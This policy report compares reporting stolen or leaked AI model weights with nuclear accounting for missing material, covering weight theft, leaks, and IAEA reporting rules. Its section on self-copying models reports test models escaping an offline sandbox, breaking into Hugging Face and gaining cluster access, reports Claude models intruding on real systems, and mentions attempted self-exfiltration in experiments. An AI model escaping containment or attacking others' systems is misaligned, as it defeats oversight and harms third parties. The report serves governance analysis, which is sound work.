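# Reporting Stolen or Leaked AI Model Weights: The Analogy with Nuclear Material Unaccounted For

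## What are model weights, and how can a state lose them?

Nuclear safeguards agreements oblige states to keep accounts of their nuclear material and to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when some of it may be missing. An international agreement on artificial intelligence could similarly oblige states to report the theft or leak of advanced AI models, though no such treaty is in force. The nuclear practice may not carry over, because a thief can steal an AI model by copying it, which leaves the original in place.

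An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers in that function, using enormous amounts of text, until the output is good. The finished numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, and they are stored in files that a thief can copy. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could protect these files, put the size of the leading models at the time in the terabytes.

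### Running and changing a model from its files

Most of the money spent on a model is spent before the weights exist. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense, as well as the work of gathering the data and doing the research behind the model. They then need only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word). The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

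Anyone who has a copy of the weights can also use the model without the developer's oversight. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. A harmless example came in July 2026 from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team was investigating a break-in and wanted AI help with more than 17,000 logged attack events, but the safety filters of commercial models blocked the work. The Record reported that the team switched to a model with openly published weights, running on its own hardware. A government with a stolen model could avoid the developer's filters in the same way.

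It would also be free to change the model. *Military adaptation* here means the further training or modification of an existing model for military use, and the arithmetic of training shows how cheap it can be. A standard estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token of training text, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model of 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a military laboratory then trained the finished model on another 1 billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand long books, it would need about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one part in 20,000 of the original run. On 64 processors that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for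 a modern data-centre chip, the original training would take about 15 years and the additional training about six and a half hours.

A rule triggered by training compute would miss this adaptation. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the original run would cross it, but the adaptation would use only 0.006% of that compute.

This example uses relatively little compute for an adaptation. Teaching a model a substantially new skill might take far more, especially with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a great deal of text as it improves by trial and error. A state would also need suitable data and people able to test the result. But an adaptation that used a hundred times as much compute as the example would still need only half a percent of the compute used to train the original model.

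### Declaring weights to an agency

If counting computation cannot detect the adaptation, an agreement could try to track the weights themselves. States would declare the weights by entering them in a register. An international body, here called "the agency", would keep the register, receive reports and carry out inspections. No such body exists, so what follows is a sketch.

A useful entry would name the model and the company that holds it, list the sites where copies are stored, and state the permitted uses. It would probably also include a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. An inspector could use the hash to confirm that a file is the declared one without learning anything about its weights. The hash would not help identify a modified copy, though, because even one step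 of further training changes it.

Weights suit a register better than most of what AI companies want to protect because they are a definite digital object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which sit in documents, code and people's memories and which a brief conversation can give away. A register would make sense only for closed weights because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies achieves nothing once a developer has published the weights.

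Deciding what counts as one item is difficult because developers save snapshots of a model during training, called checkpoints, and build derivative models from them. An agreement would have to say which checkpoints and derivative models need their own entries.

Private companies hold most of the weights that matter, but the state would be the party to the agreement and would have to report a loss. In that sense, a state can "lose" weights it never possessed, through theft, a leak, unexplained copying, or a model copying itself. *Exfiltration* is the unauthorised transfer of weights, by any of these means, out of the place where they are held.

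### Theft by an outsider or an insider

A thief may be a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a company's network or an employee who walks out with a drive. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed the ways someone might get the weights. The list has 38 distinct attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's study. RAND looked for real-world use of each vector and included one without public evidence only when enough of its experts vouched for it.

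The study then matched five security levels to five classes of attacker. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs. SL2 is meant to stop professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the routine operations of leading state hackers. SL5 should plausibly withstand an operation that the most capable states treat as a top priority. These levels date from 2024 but remain the common vocabulary. In 2026 a separate group published the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns the top level into requirements for data centres.

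Laboratories now tend to describe their security measures instead of stating a security level. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, partly because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers. OpenAI promises further controls on access to weights in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither company says in its post where it falls on RAND's scale, so outsiders cannot tell which attackers either company could stop today.

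There is some reason to doubt that anyone has reached the top of the scale. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which still has to be designed and built, came eighth. Some of the paper's contributors disclose that they sell security services and stand to gain from such priorities. Still, people who expected companies to keep out a determined state without help would be unlikely to put deterrence first.

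No confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weight files in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. In one of the nearest cases, in May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source software library, and used it to reach two OpenAI employees' devices. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, OpenAI found that the attackers had extracted only a limited set of credentials from code repositories. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected through a public interface, copies a model's behaviour but not its files, so the campaigns by six Chinese firms described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) are not weight theft either.

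The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A competent thief tries to leave no trace, and a company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### Leaks

The known losses of weights are leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. RAND cites press reports on both events and describes at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leak irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its time.

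Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their model weights to outsiders, and the weights leaked from there, so nobody needed to break into either company. A register that covered only the developer's own data centres would not have included the leaked copies.

Someone evidently posted these files on purpose, but a leak can also be an accident, such as a storage folder left open to the internet. Public leaks of either kind are the easiest losses to report, because anyone can see the evidence online. They are also the hardest to undo, so the agency could record that control had been lost but do little to restore it.

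### Copies that nobody can explain

A company's records might list four copies of a model when an audit finds five, or a log might show a large transfer from the storage system that no one can say who ordered. Either could be a forgotten backup or the only visible trace of a theft. Such cases are the closest equivalent to what nuclear accountants call material unaccounted for, a difference between recorded and measured amounts that has not yet been explained. They would also give a dishonest state its best opportunity to blame a thief for a copy it had made itself.

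There is no well-documented public case of missing weights, but an episode at OpenAI shows how a company can lose track of weights without any wrongdoing. After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI set out to shut down a family of internal research models. According to its technical report, staff had reported by 23 July that every workload was stopped and the weights were locked down. They then found another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI missed it at first even though the company was searching its own systems during an emergency and had every reason to be thorough.

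Copies on personal machines make counting harder still. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects them to move the weights back to data centres.

### Models that copy themselves

A model that can operate computers could in principle send its own weights elsewhere. *…but have the weights left the server?*, a critical blog post from 2026, says that models have attempted this many times in experiments. There is no confirmed case outside the laboratory, but whether a model could do this became a practical question in the summer of 2026.

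That July, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found previously unknown software flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report lists production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories among what they obtained there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also lists internal datasets and credentials. Neither list includes OpenAI's weights.

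A list of what investigators found does not prove that nothing else left, and the models had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The blog post therefore demands that OpenAI show independent experts that no copy is running elsewhere, though it concedes that one is not very likely. An unnoticed transfer would be harder, though not impossible, because a terabyte of weights would be nearly 1,400 times larger than one 731-megabyte file that the models downloaded during the incident. OpenAI (2026) reports that it afterwards deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had driven the attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

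Anthropic is more explicit. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of them. The company adds that these tests run on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This is still the company's own account.

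There is no public evidence that weights left either company. A treaty drafter should worry more about how long both companies took to notice what their models were doing. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face break-in about a week after the event, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest incidents in Anthropic's July review dated from April. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer. If any of these incidents had involved weights, even a state that fully intended to honour a strict duty to report would not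 have known for days or months that it had anything to report.

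## How does nuclear accounting detect missing material?

Under nuclear safeguards, the operator of a plant keeps a running account of its nuclear material, measures what is there at fixed intervals, and reports both figures to the IAEA through its government. IAEA inspectors check these figures with their own measurements. If enough material has gone missing, the account and the measurement will disagree, even if nobody saw it leave.

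How much missing material matters depends on what a state could do with it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for waste in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

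Nuclear accounting also has to detect a loss quickly. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could make bomb components from plutonium metal in seven to ten days, from pure plutonium oxide in one to three weeks, and from spent reactor fuel in one to three months. The IAEA therefore aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within 30 days, according to Japan's atomic energy research agency (JAEA, 2009).

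### Keeping the books

The basic unit of nuclear accounting is the *material balance area*, a zone whose operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary and, when necessary, everything inside it. A reactor is usually a single area, but a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to separate out the plutonium, may have several. Operators take the measurements used in the accounts at *key measurement points*, such as the tank where dissolved fuel enters the process, the point where the finished product leaves, and the places where material is stored.

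A facility records every increase or decrease in its nuclear material in a ledger. Most entries are receipts and shipments, but there are also entries for the plutonium that reactors create and the uranium they use up. Other entries cover measured waste and "other loss", which includes accidents and theft.

The state passes these entries to the IAEA in *inventory change reports*. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) gives the deadline as 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred, so the state can report a 1 March shipment as late as 30 April. Unusual circumstances, such as a suspected loss, call for a separate special report.

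The ledger records only what should be present. The operator checks this against what is actually there by taking a *physical inventory*, usually once a year, in which every batch in the area is listed and measured. The state has 30 days to send the IAEA the list and a report comparing it with the ledger.

### Closing the balance

The comparison itself is simple arithmetic, and its result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

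MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

The sum in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg in spent fuel and sends out 7,950 kg in product and waste. Its book inventory is 350 kg. If the operator then measures 330 kg, MUF is 20 kg. MUF is sometimes negative, which means that the operator has measured more material than the book inventory.

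When material moves from one area to another, both the shipper and the receiver measure it, and their measurements rarely agree exactly. The receiver first enters the shipper's figure, then measures the material and records any discrepancy as the *shipper/receiver difference*. In the IAEA's example, a drum listed at 100 kg holds 95 kg, so the difference is 5 kg. Without this separate entry, the 5 kg would count toward the receiver's MUF, even though the error or loss might have occurred at the shipper's plant or in transit.

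Spent fuel is particularly hard to account for because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a fuel assembly. The reactor operator instead calculates the amount from the fuel's history in the reactor. *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, a technical paper on reprocessing plants, puts the uncertainty of such calculations at 5–10%.

### Counting items and measuring bulk material

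At a reactor, the operator can count fuel assemblies and check their serial numbers. This is called *item accounting*, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. A nonzero MUF points to a bookkeeping mistake or a missing item, and someone has to find out which.

A correct count is not sufficient, because a diverter can put a dummy in place of the real thing. (*Diversion* is a state's own removal of declared material from its permitted use.) Inspectors therefore test a random sample of the items. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is:

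n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty. If a store holds 200 sealed cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter who wants 8 kg must empty at least four. Inspectors must test 88 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four. The diverter could instead take 40 grams from every can. Every can tested would then be missing material, but inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to detect a 2% shortfall.

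*Bulk accounting* applies to powders, liquids and gases, and its MUF is almost never zero. Scales and chemical analyses have errors, and a small sample may not represent the whole tank. Powder also sticks to equipment and collects in cracks, and some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure. A large bulk plant that reported a MUF of exactly zero every year would look suspicious.

The expected error in closing a material balance varies with the type of facility. The IAEA's benchmark is 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 4% at a separate scrap store and 25% at a separate waste store.

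### When does a discrepancy raise an alarm?

Some discrepancy is normal at a bulk plant, so inspectors need to know how much to expect. They use the standard error of MUF, written σ (sigma), which measures the spread of results that measurement error alone would produce. Analysts calculate it from the errors of all the measurements in the balance. If the errors are independent, σ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the plant above had an error of 0.7% on its 8,000 kg of input and a similar, independent error on its output, each would contribute about 56 kg, and σ would be about 79 kg.

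Some of these errors are random and shrink as the operator repeats the measurement. Others are systematic. For example, a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, so the total error grows with the amount of material measured.

Burr, Bonner and colleagues describe the usual rule in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, which is to raise an alarm when MUF exceeds two to three sigma. MUF combines many separate measurements, so its errors roughly follow a normal distribution. If nothing is missing, a two-sigma threshold will give a false alarm about 2.3% of the time and a three-sigma threshold about 0.13% of the time. A lower threshold detects smaller losses but causes more false alarms, each of which means investigating a plant where nothing is missing.

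Inspectors can reliably detect only losses well above the alarm threshold. If they accept false alarms 5% of the time, they can set the threshold at 1.65 sigma. A true loss of exactly 1.65 sigma would then trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. To have a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.65 sigma above the threshold, or about 3.3 sigma in all.

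At a large plant this is a lot of plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to produce 8 tons a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with a 1% error:

- sigma is 80 kg
- the alarm threshold is 1.65 × 80 = 132 kg
- the loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time is 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

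Smaller losses would usually go undetected. A loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, would trigger the alarm about 26% of the time. A loss of 8 kg would trigger it about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% rate of false alarms when nothing is missing. The MUF of 20 kg in the earlier example is a quarter of sigma, so nobody would investigate it on statistical grounds, even though it is two and a half significant quantities.

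### Looking for small, repeated losses

A diverter can take material gradually. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by a Japanese group critical of the country's plutonium programme, points out that MUF could stay below one significant quantity each year and still exceed it over several years. Inspectors therefore also check the running total, or cumulative MUF, because repeated thefts add up over time while random errors tend to cancel out.

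*Sequential tests* apply the same idea to a series of balances. A common one is Page's test, which keeps a score P and updates it after each balance:

new P = the larger of 0 and (old P + MUF/σ − k)

The analyst chooses the allowance k and a threshold for the score. Subtracting k each time keeps ordinary errors from building up, and the floor of zero stops a run of apparent gains from hiding a later loss. Suppose a state removes one sigma of material every month, and the analyst sets k at 0.5 and the threshold at 4. The score then rises by about 0.5 a month on average and reaches the threshold after roughly eight months. A three-sigma test applied to each month separately would have only about a 2% chance of raising an alarm in any given month.

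A small k is better for detecting slow losses and a large k for sudden ones, so Burr and colleagues suggest running both versions together. They also recommend adjusting each balance for the value expected from earlier balances, which usually makes losses late in the year easier to detect.

None of these methods is best against every diverter. Burr and colleagues find that a single year-end test is slightly better than frequent tests at detecting a loss spread over the whole year, but much worse at detecting an abrupt one. The annual test also comes too late to meet a 30-day detection goal and, as JAEA notes, cannot show when during the year the loss happened. A diverter can also exploit its timing by taking half the material before the test and half after it.

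### Miller's and Lyman's criticism

The calculation for the 8,000 kg plant is a version of an argument that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 1990. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisits it. Miller estimated that, with a 1% error and one physical inventory a year, a diversion at Rokkasho would have to exceed 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could be 95% confident that it had happened. His figure is slightly below 264 kg because it implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

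The IAEA had known about the problem. According to Lyman, it once used a relaxed standard for large plants, based on what measurement could realistically detect, but left it out of the criteria issued in 1991. Some observers saw the omission as a move to stricter accounting. Lyman, then a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suspected that it also hid how poorly measurement could detect missing material.

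Miller had allowed that better technology could change his conclusion by reducing measurement errors, allowing weekly balances and improving the measurement of waste. Lyman found little progress on measurement errors, since the benchmark for reprocessing was still 1% in 2001. The IAEA gave the same figure in 2022. The benchmark dates from the 1970s and is not a measurement of any particular plant, so a modern plant may do better. But the statistical core of Miller's argument seems sound, and people close to the IAEA accept it. Burr and colleagues, one of whom works there, write that plants with a large throughput typically cannot reach a 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity over a year.

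Lyman also argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as the public does in airport security. At the 8,000 kg plant, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from about 6% to only 23%, and most of the extra alarms would be false. Substantially better detection requires a smaller sigma or evidence other than the material balance.

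### Closing the gap with frequent balances

One way to shrink sigma is to close the balance more often, so that less material passes through in each period. If the error stays at 1% of the material handled, the 8,000 kg plant would look like this:

| Balance closed | Plutonium handled | Sigma | Loss detected 95% of the time | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
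| Every month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.8 |
| Every week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | 0.6 |

The weekly figure meets the IAEA's goal for a sudden loss, and Miller reached the same conclusion about weekly balances. But the table is a best case. A 5% false-alarm rate every week would mean two or three false alarms a year on average. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole year, inspectors would have to raise the threshold to about 3.1 sigma. The detectable loss would then rise to about 7 kg, still just under one significant quantity.

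A bigger difficulty is that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, as Lyman notes, so plants cannot do one every week. They instead use *near-real-time accountancy*, in which the operator estimates how much material is still in the process without emptying the equipment. Calculating balances more often does not in itself reduce the errors in these estimates.

Systematic error can also look like a state removing material. An instrument that is off by 1% can produce a false loss of 1.5 kg every week, or about 80 kg a year. More frequent balances do not help to distinguish this error from a real removal unless somebody recalibrates the instrument or measures with another one.

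The IAEA has still found near-real-time accountancy useful. In *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, an IAEA talk about a Japanese site with four large plutonium facilities, Richet (2014) says that standard accountancy there would not give high confidence of timely detection. The facilities began adopting near-real-time accountancy in 1999. For Rokkasho, however, *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* finds that even the most optimistic near-real-time methods would have a low chance of detecting an 8 kg loss.

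That paper recommends watching the process itself. JAEA describes a system that records the level, density and temperature of the solution in a plant's tanks. If the level drops when the operator has declared no transfer, inspectors can ask about a specific event at a specific time, even if the amount is too small to matter in the annual balance.

More sophisticated analysis of the same measurements has not easily improved detection. Shoman and Burr (2021), in *Impact of Safeguards Measurement Errors on Deep Neural Networks*, found that the machine-learning method they studied did worse than traditional statistics. The method needed data from many measurement campaigns, each with its own systematic error, and combining those data made a real loss harder to see.

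### Seals and cameras

The IAEA also tries to establish that nobody has touched the material since it was last verified, which it calls maintaining *continuity of knowledge*. It does this through *containment* and *surveillance*. Containment means the walls, tanks and containers that prevent undetected access, and surveillance means watching them, mostly with cameras and other recording devices.

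Seals cover the joints and openings. A simple seal closes a loop of wire and has unique markings, so a diverter cannot easily replace it with a copy. An electronic seal continuously monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs each time someone opens the loop. Radiation detectors at doorways can register nuclear material as it passes.

Seals and cameras save inspectors a great deal of measuring. If a reactor core has stayed under seal since the last inspection, inspectors can accept the earlier record of its contents until the operator next opens it. Where material is difficult to measure again, the IAEA normally uses two such devices together. A broken seal or failed camera does not prove that anyone removed material, so inspectors measure it again to find out.

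According to CNIC, the Japanese government answered its critics by pointing out that material balances are not the only safeguard. This is reasonable up to a point, since a diverter who could hide 8 kg within measurement error would still have to carry it past the cameras and detectors. But Burr and colleagues note that the chance of detection by such equipment is difficult to quantify, so nobody can add it to the statistical calculation to show that the gap has closed. Seals also preserve only what inspectors already knew, so if inspectors measured a drum of waste badly before sealing it, they know no more about its contents when they open it.

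Lyman's doubt is more political: the team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho named full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator as the most important reason for its success, and a state that was diverting plutonium would not cooperate. He also cites Britain's Thorp plant, where the operator had called near-real-time accountancy "fully operational" before a leak containing about 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months. The extra measures probably make a sudden theft much riskier, but they offer less protection against a slow diversion by the people who run the plant.

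### Hiding a diversion within measurement error

The simplest way to hide a diversion, which the IAEA calls *diversion into MUF*, requires no false records. A state removes some material, measures the remainder honestly and lets the loss appear as part of MUF. If the plant with a MUF of 20 kg had also lost 8 kg in this way, its MUF would be 28 kg, which is about a third of sigma and far below any alarm threshold. The method works best where sigma is large, so a state planning to use it would have a motive to tolerate poor measurements and let badly characterised scrap pile up.

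A more careful diverter could also bring MUF back down. Suppose the plant sends out waste containing 32 kg of plutonium, but the operator declares 40 kg. The recorded decrease is 8 kg too large, so MUF returns to 20 kg. With the IAEA's 25% benchmark for waste, the error on 40 kg would be 10 kg, so a false declaration of this size would be hard to expose. Inspectors call such entries "MUF tuners" and watch for unusual trends in them.

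The state could also take material from a container and leave the old figure in the books. Inspectors can detect this by measuring containers themselves and comparing their results with the operator's. They then recalculate MUF from their own figures, which can reveal a diversion hidden in MUF, in false container records or in both. But their measurements also have errors, and they normally check only a sample of the containers.

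### What a discrepancy proves

MUF gives a range for the possible loss. With a MUF of 20 kg and a sigma of 80 kg, the 95% range is 20 ± 160 kg, from an apparent gain of 140 kg to a loss of 180 kg. The plant may have lost nothing, or it may have lost enough for 22 bombs, even though its books balanced to within 0.25% of throughput. Even this range assumes that the operator kept honest records and that the analysts estimated sigma correctly.

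The IAEA therefore tells states that MUF is an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, and is not in itself a sign that any was diverted. If MUF is well above three sigma, measurement error is an unlikely explanation, and inspectors have good reason to demand another. The missing plutonium may be stuck in the equipment or in a mislabeled waste drum. It may have leaked, an employee may have stolen it, or the government may have taken it for a weapon. Any of these can produce the same MUF. To find out which happened, inspectors have to open the equipment, measure again, and compare the operator's explanation with the seals, camera recordings and process data.

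## What must states report when nuclear material is lost or stolen?

A state that loses nuclear material may have to report the loss under two treaties. Its safeguards agreement requires it to tell the IAEA that material may be missing, whatever the cause, so that the IAEA can check whether the state itself took it. A separate treaty on physical protection requires it to warn other governments of a theft so that they can help recover the material.

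Safeguards agreements follow a model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees its work, asked for it to be the basis of agreements with states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* opened for signature in 1980, and its parties amended it in 2005. National laws add duties for the companies that hold the material. The United States is a useful example because its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate rules for thefts and for discrepancies in accounting records. Many states also report incidents voluntarily to an IAEA database.

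| Report | From | To | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine safeguards report | State | IAEA | A change in inventory, or a physical inventory | 30 days after the month ends, or after the inventory |
| Special safeguards report | State | IAEA | A possible loss, or a failure of containment | "Without delay" |
| Theft notice under the Convention | State | Other states concerned, and the IAEA "where appropriate" | A theft or a credible threat of one | "As soon as possible" |
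| US report of theft or loss | Company | NRC | Discovery of a loss, theft or attempted theft | One hour |
| US inventory report | Company | NRC | A physical inventory | Usually 45 or 60 days from its start |
| Database report | State | IAEA | Material outside regulatory control | None, as reporting is voluntary |

### Routine and special reports to the IAEA

Routine reports are too slow for a theft, because the state can take up to two months to report a loss that the operator noticed immediately. If nobody notices the loss, the missing material may appear only as part of the material unaccounted for (MUF) after the next physical inventory.

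Paragraph 68 of the IAEA model therefore requires a special report in two situations:

- An unusual incident leads the state to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more than a specified amount of material.
- The containment has unexpectedly changed so much that somebody could remove material without authorisation.

A state would have to report a hole in the wall of a plutonium store even if every can still seemed to be there. The state and the IAEA set the minimum reportable loss in their Subsidiary Arrangements, a document that details how they will apply the safeguards agreement.

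The state does not have to prove a theft or name a culprit before it reports. But "without delay" sets no deadline in hours, and the duty to report a loss begins only when the state believes there may have been one. That condition is hard to avoid, since a state cannot report a loss it does not suspect, but it also gives an embarrassed government some room to keep investigating and call the matter a bookkeeping problem. The rule on containment leaves less room, because a hole in a wall is easier to confirm than a loss of powder.

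Paragraph 97 extends the special-report requirement to international shipments. It sets no minimum loss of its own, and a significant delay in transit can be enough to require a report. The exporting state remains responsible for the material until the receiving state takes over, which must happen no later than the material's arrival. Countries along the route do not become responsible merely because the material crosses their territory. For a shipment of more than 1 kg of plutonium, the exporter must normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before preparing the shipment, so the IAEA knows what should arrive and when.

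### What the IAEA can do after a report

Under the IAEA model, inspectors on a routine visit can investigate possible causes of MUF but have access only to the records and to places agreed in advance. After a special report, the IAEA can make a *special inspection*, which may involve extra visits, more information or access to other locations. It can also do this without a special report if it considers the state's explanations inadequate.

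Inspectors can compare the state's account with operators' records, which the state must ensure are kept for at least five years. These records must describe what the operator did to find the cause and size of any accidental or unmeasured loss. Inspectors can also make their own measurements and check the instruments.

Before a special inspection, however, the IAEA and the state must consult, and inspectors get the additional access only if the state agrees. If it refuses, either side can take the dispute to the Board or ask for arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The agreement allows 30 days for each of these steps before either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment, so filling the panel could easily take two months.

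That is too slow if the missing plutonium could be in a bomb within weeks. Paragraph 18 therefore lets the Board decide that an action is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to take it immediately, even during a dispute, but the IAEA still cannot force its way in.

If the doubts remain, the Board can act under paragraph 19 by finding that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even if it does not find that the state diverted anything. The Board may then report the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, and the IAEA's Statute allows the Board to cut off assistance or suspend a member's privileges. Before taking any of these steps, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

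This provision is important for doubtful claims of theft. If a government reports that thieves took 10 kg of plutonium, and inspectors find no evidence for or against the claim, a plain reading of paragraph 19 would let the Board refer the case to the Security Council without proving that the government itself took the plutonium. The Board might not do so, however, because the paragraph uses the word "may" and the Board's members are governments with their own interests.

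A special report does little to warn neighbouring states. Paragraph 5 forbids the IAEA to share with other states what it learns through safeguards, except for specific information that the Board needs and summaries that the states concerned agree to publish. If a thief were taking the material towards a border, the government on the other side could not count on the IAEA's safeguards staff to warn it.

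### Warning other states of a theft

Article 5 of the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* covers theft, robbery and any other unlawful taking of nuclear material. When one occurs, a state must take "appropriate steps" to inform other states that appear to be concerned. The duty also applies to credible threats of theft, and there is no minimum quantity. The wording doesn't limit the duty to the state that lost the material, so a government whose police learn of a theft abroad probably has it too.

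After the report, governments exchange information, coordinate through diplomatic or other agreed channels, and return the material if they recover it. If a state asks for help, they must provide it "to the maximum feasible extent", subject to their national law. The Convention also requires its parties to punish theft, robbery, embezzlement and smuggling of nuclear material.

Article 5 does not give anyone the right to inspect the plant or its records, though. If a government invented a theft, other states could still compare its story with their own intelligence.

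A reluctant government can also limit what it discloses. It decides which other states are concerned and when it is appropriate to inform the IAEA. Article 6 lets it withhold information that its national law forbids it to share, or that would endanger its security or the protection of the material. These exceptions may matter little in an ordinary theft, because a government that has lost plutonium to criminals should want help, but they would matter much more if an honest account revealed a secret programme.

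The 2005 Amendment strengthened the protection of material more than the reporting of theft. According to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*, it extended the Convention's protection requirements to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The original requirements mainly concerned international transport. States must now maintain a protection regime that includes rapid measures to find and, where appropriate, recover missing or stolen material. They must also share information about sabotage and credible threats of sabotage.

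The original 1980 Convention already required states to report theft. Its wording, as given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CPPNM and Amendment*, is almost the same as the Amendment's, except that it refers to "international organizations" without naming the IAEA. The Amendment binds only the states that join it, and 50 parties to the original Convention had not done so when the Amendment came into force in 2016.

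### One hour for a theft, weeks for a discrepancy

In the United States, the license holder makes the first report. The federal regulation *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, published in the eCFR, requires anyone licensed to hold at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-235 or uranium-233 to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of discovering a loss, or an actual or attempted theft or unlawful diversion.

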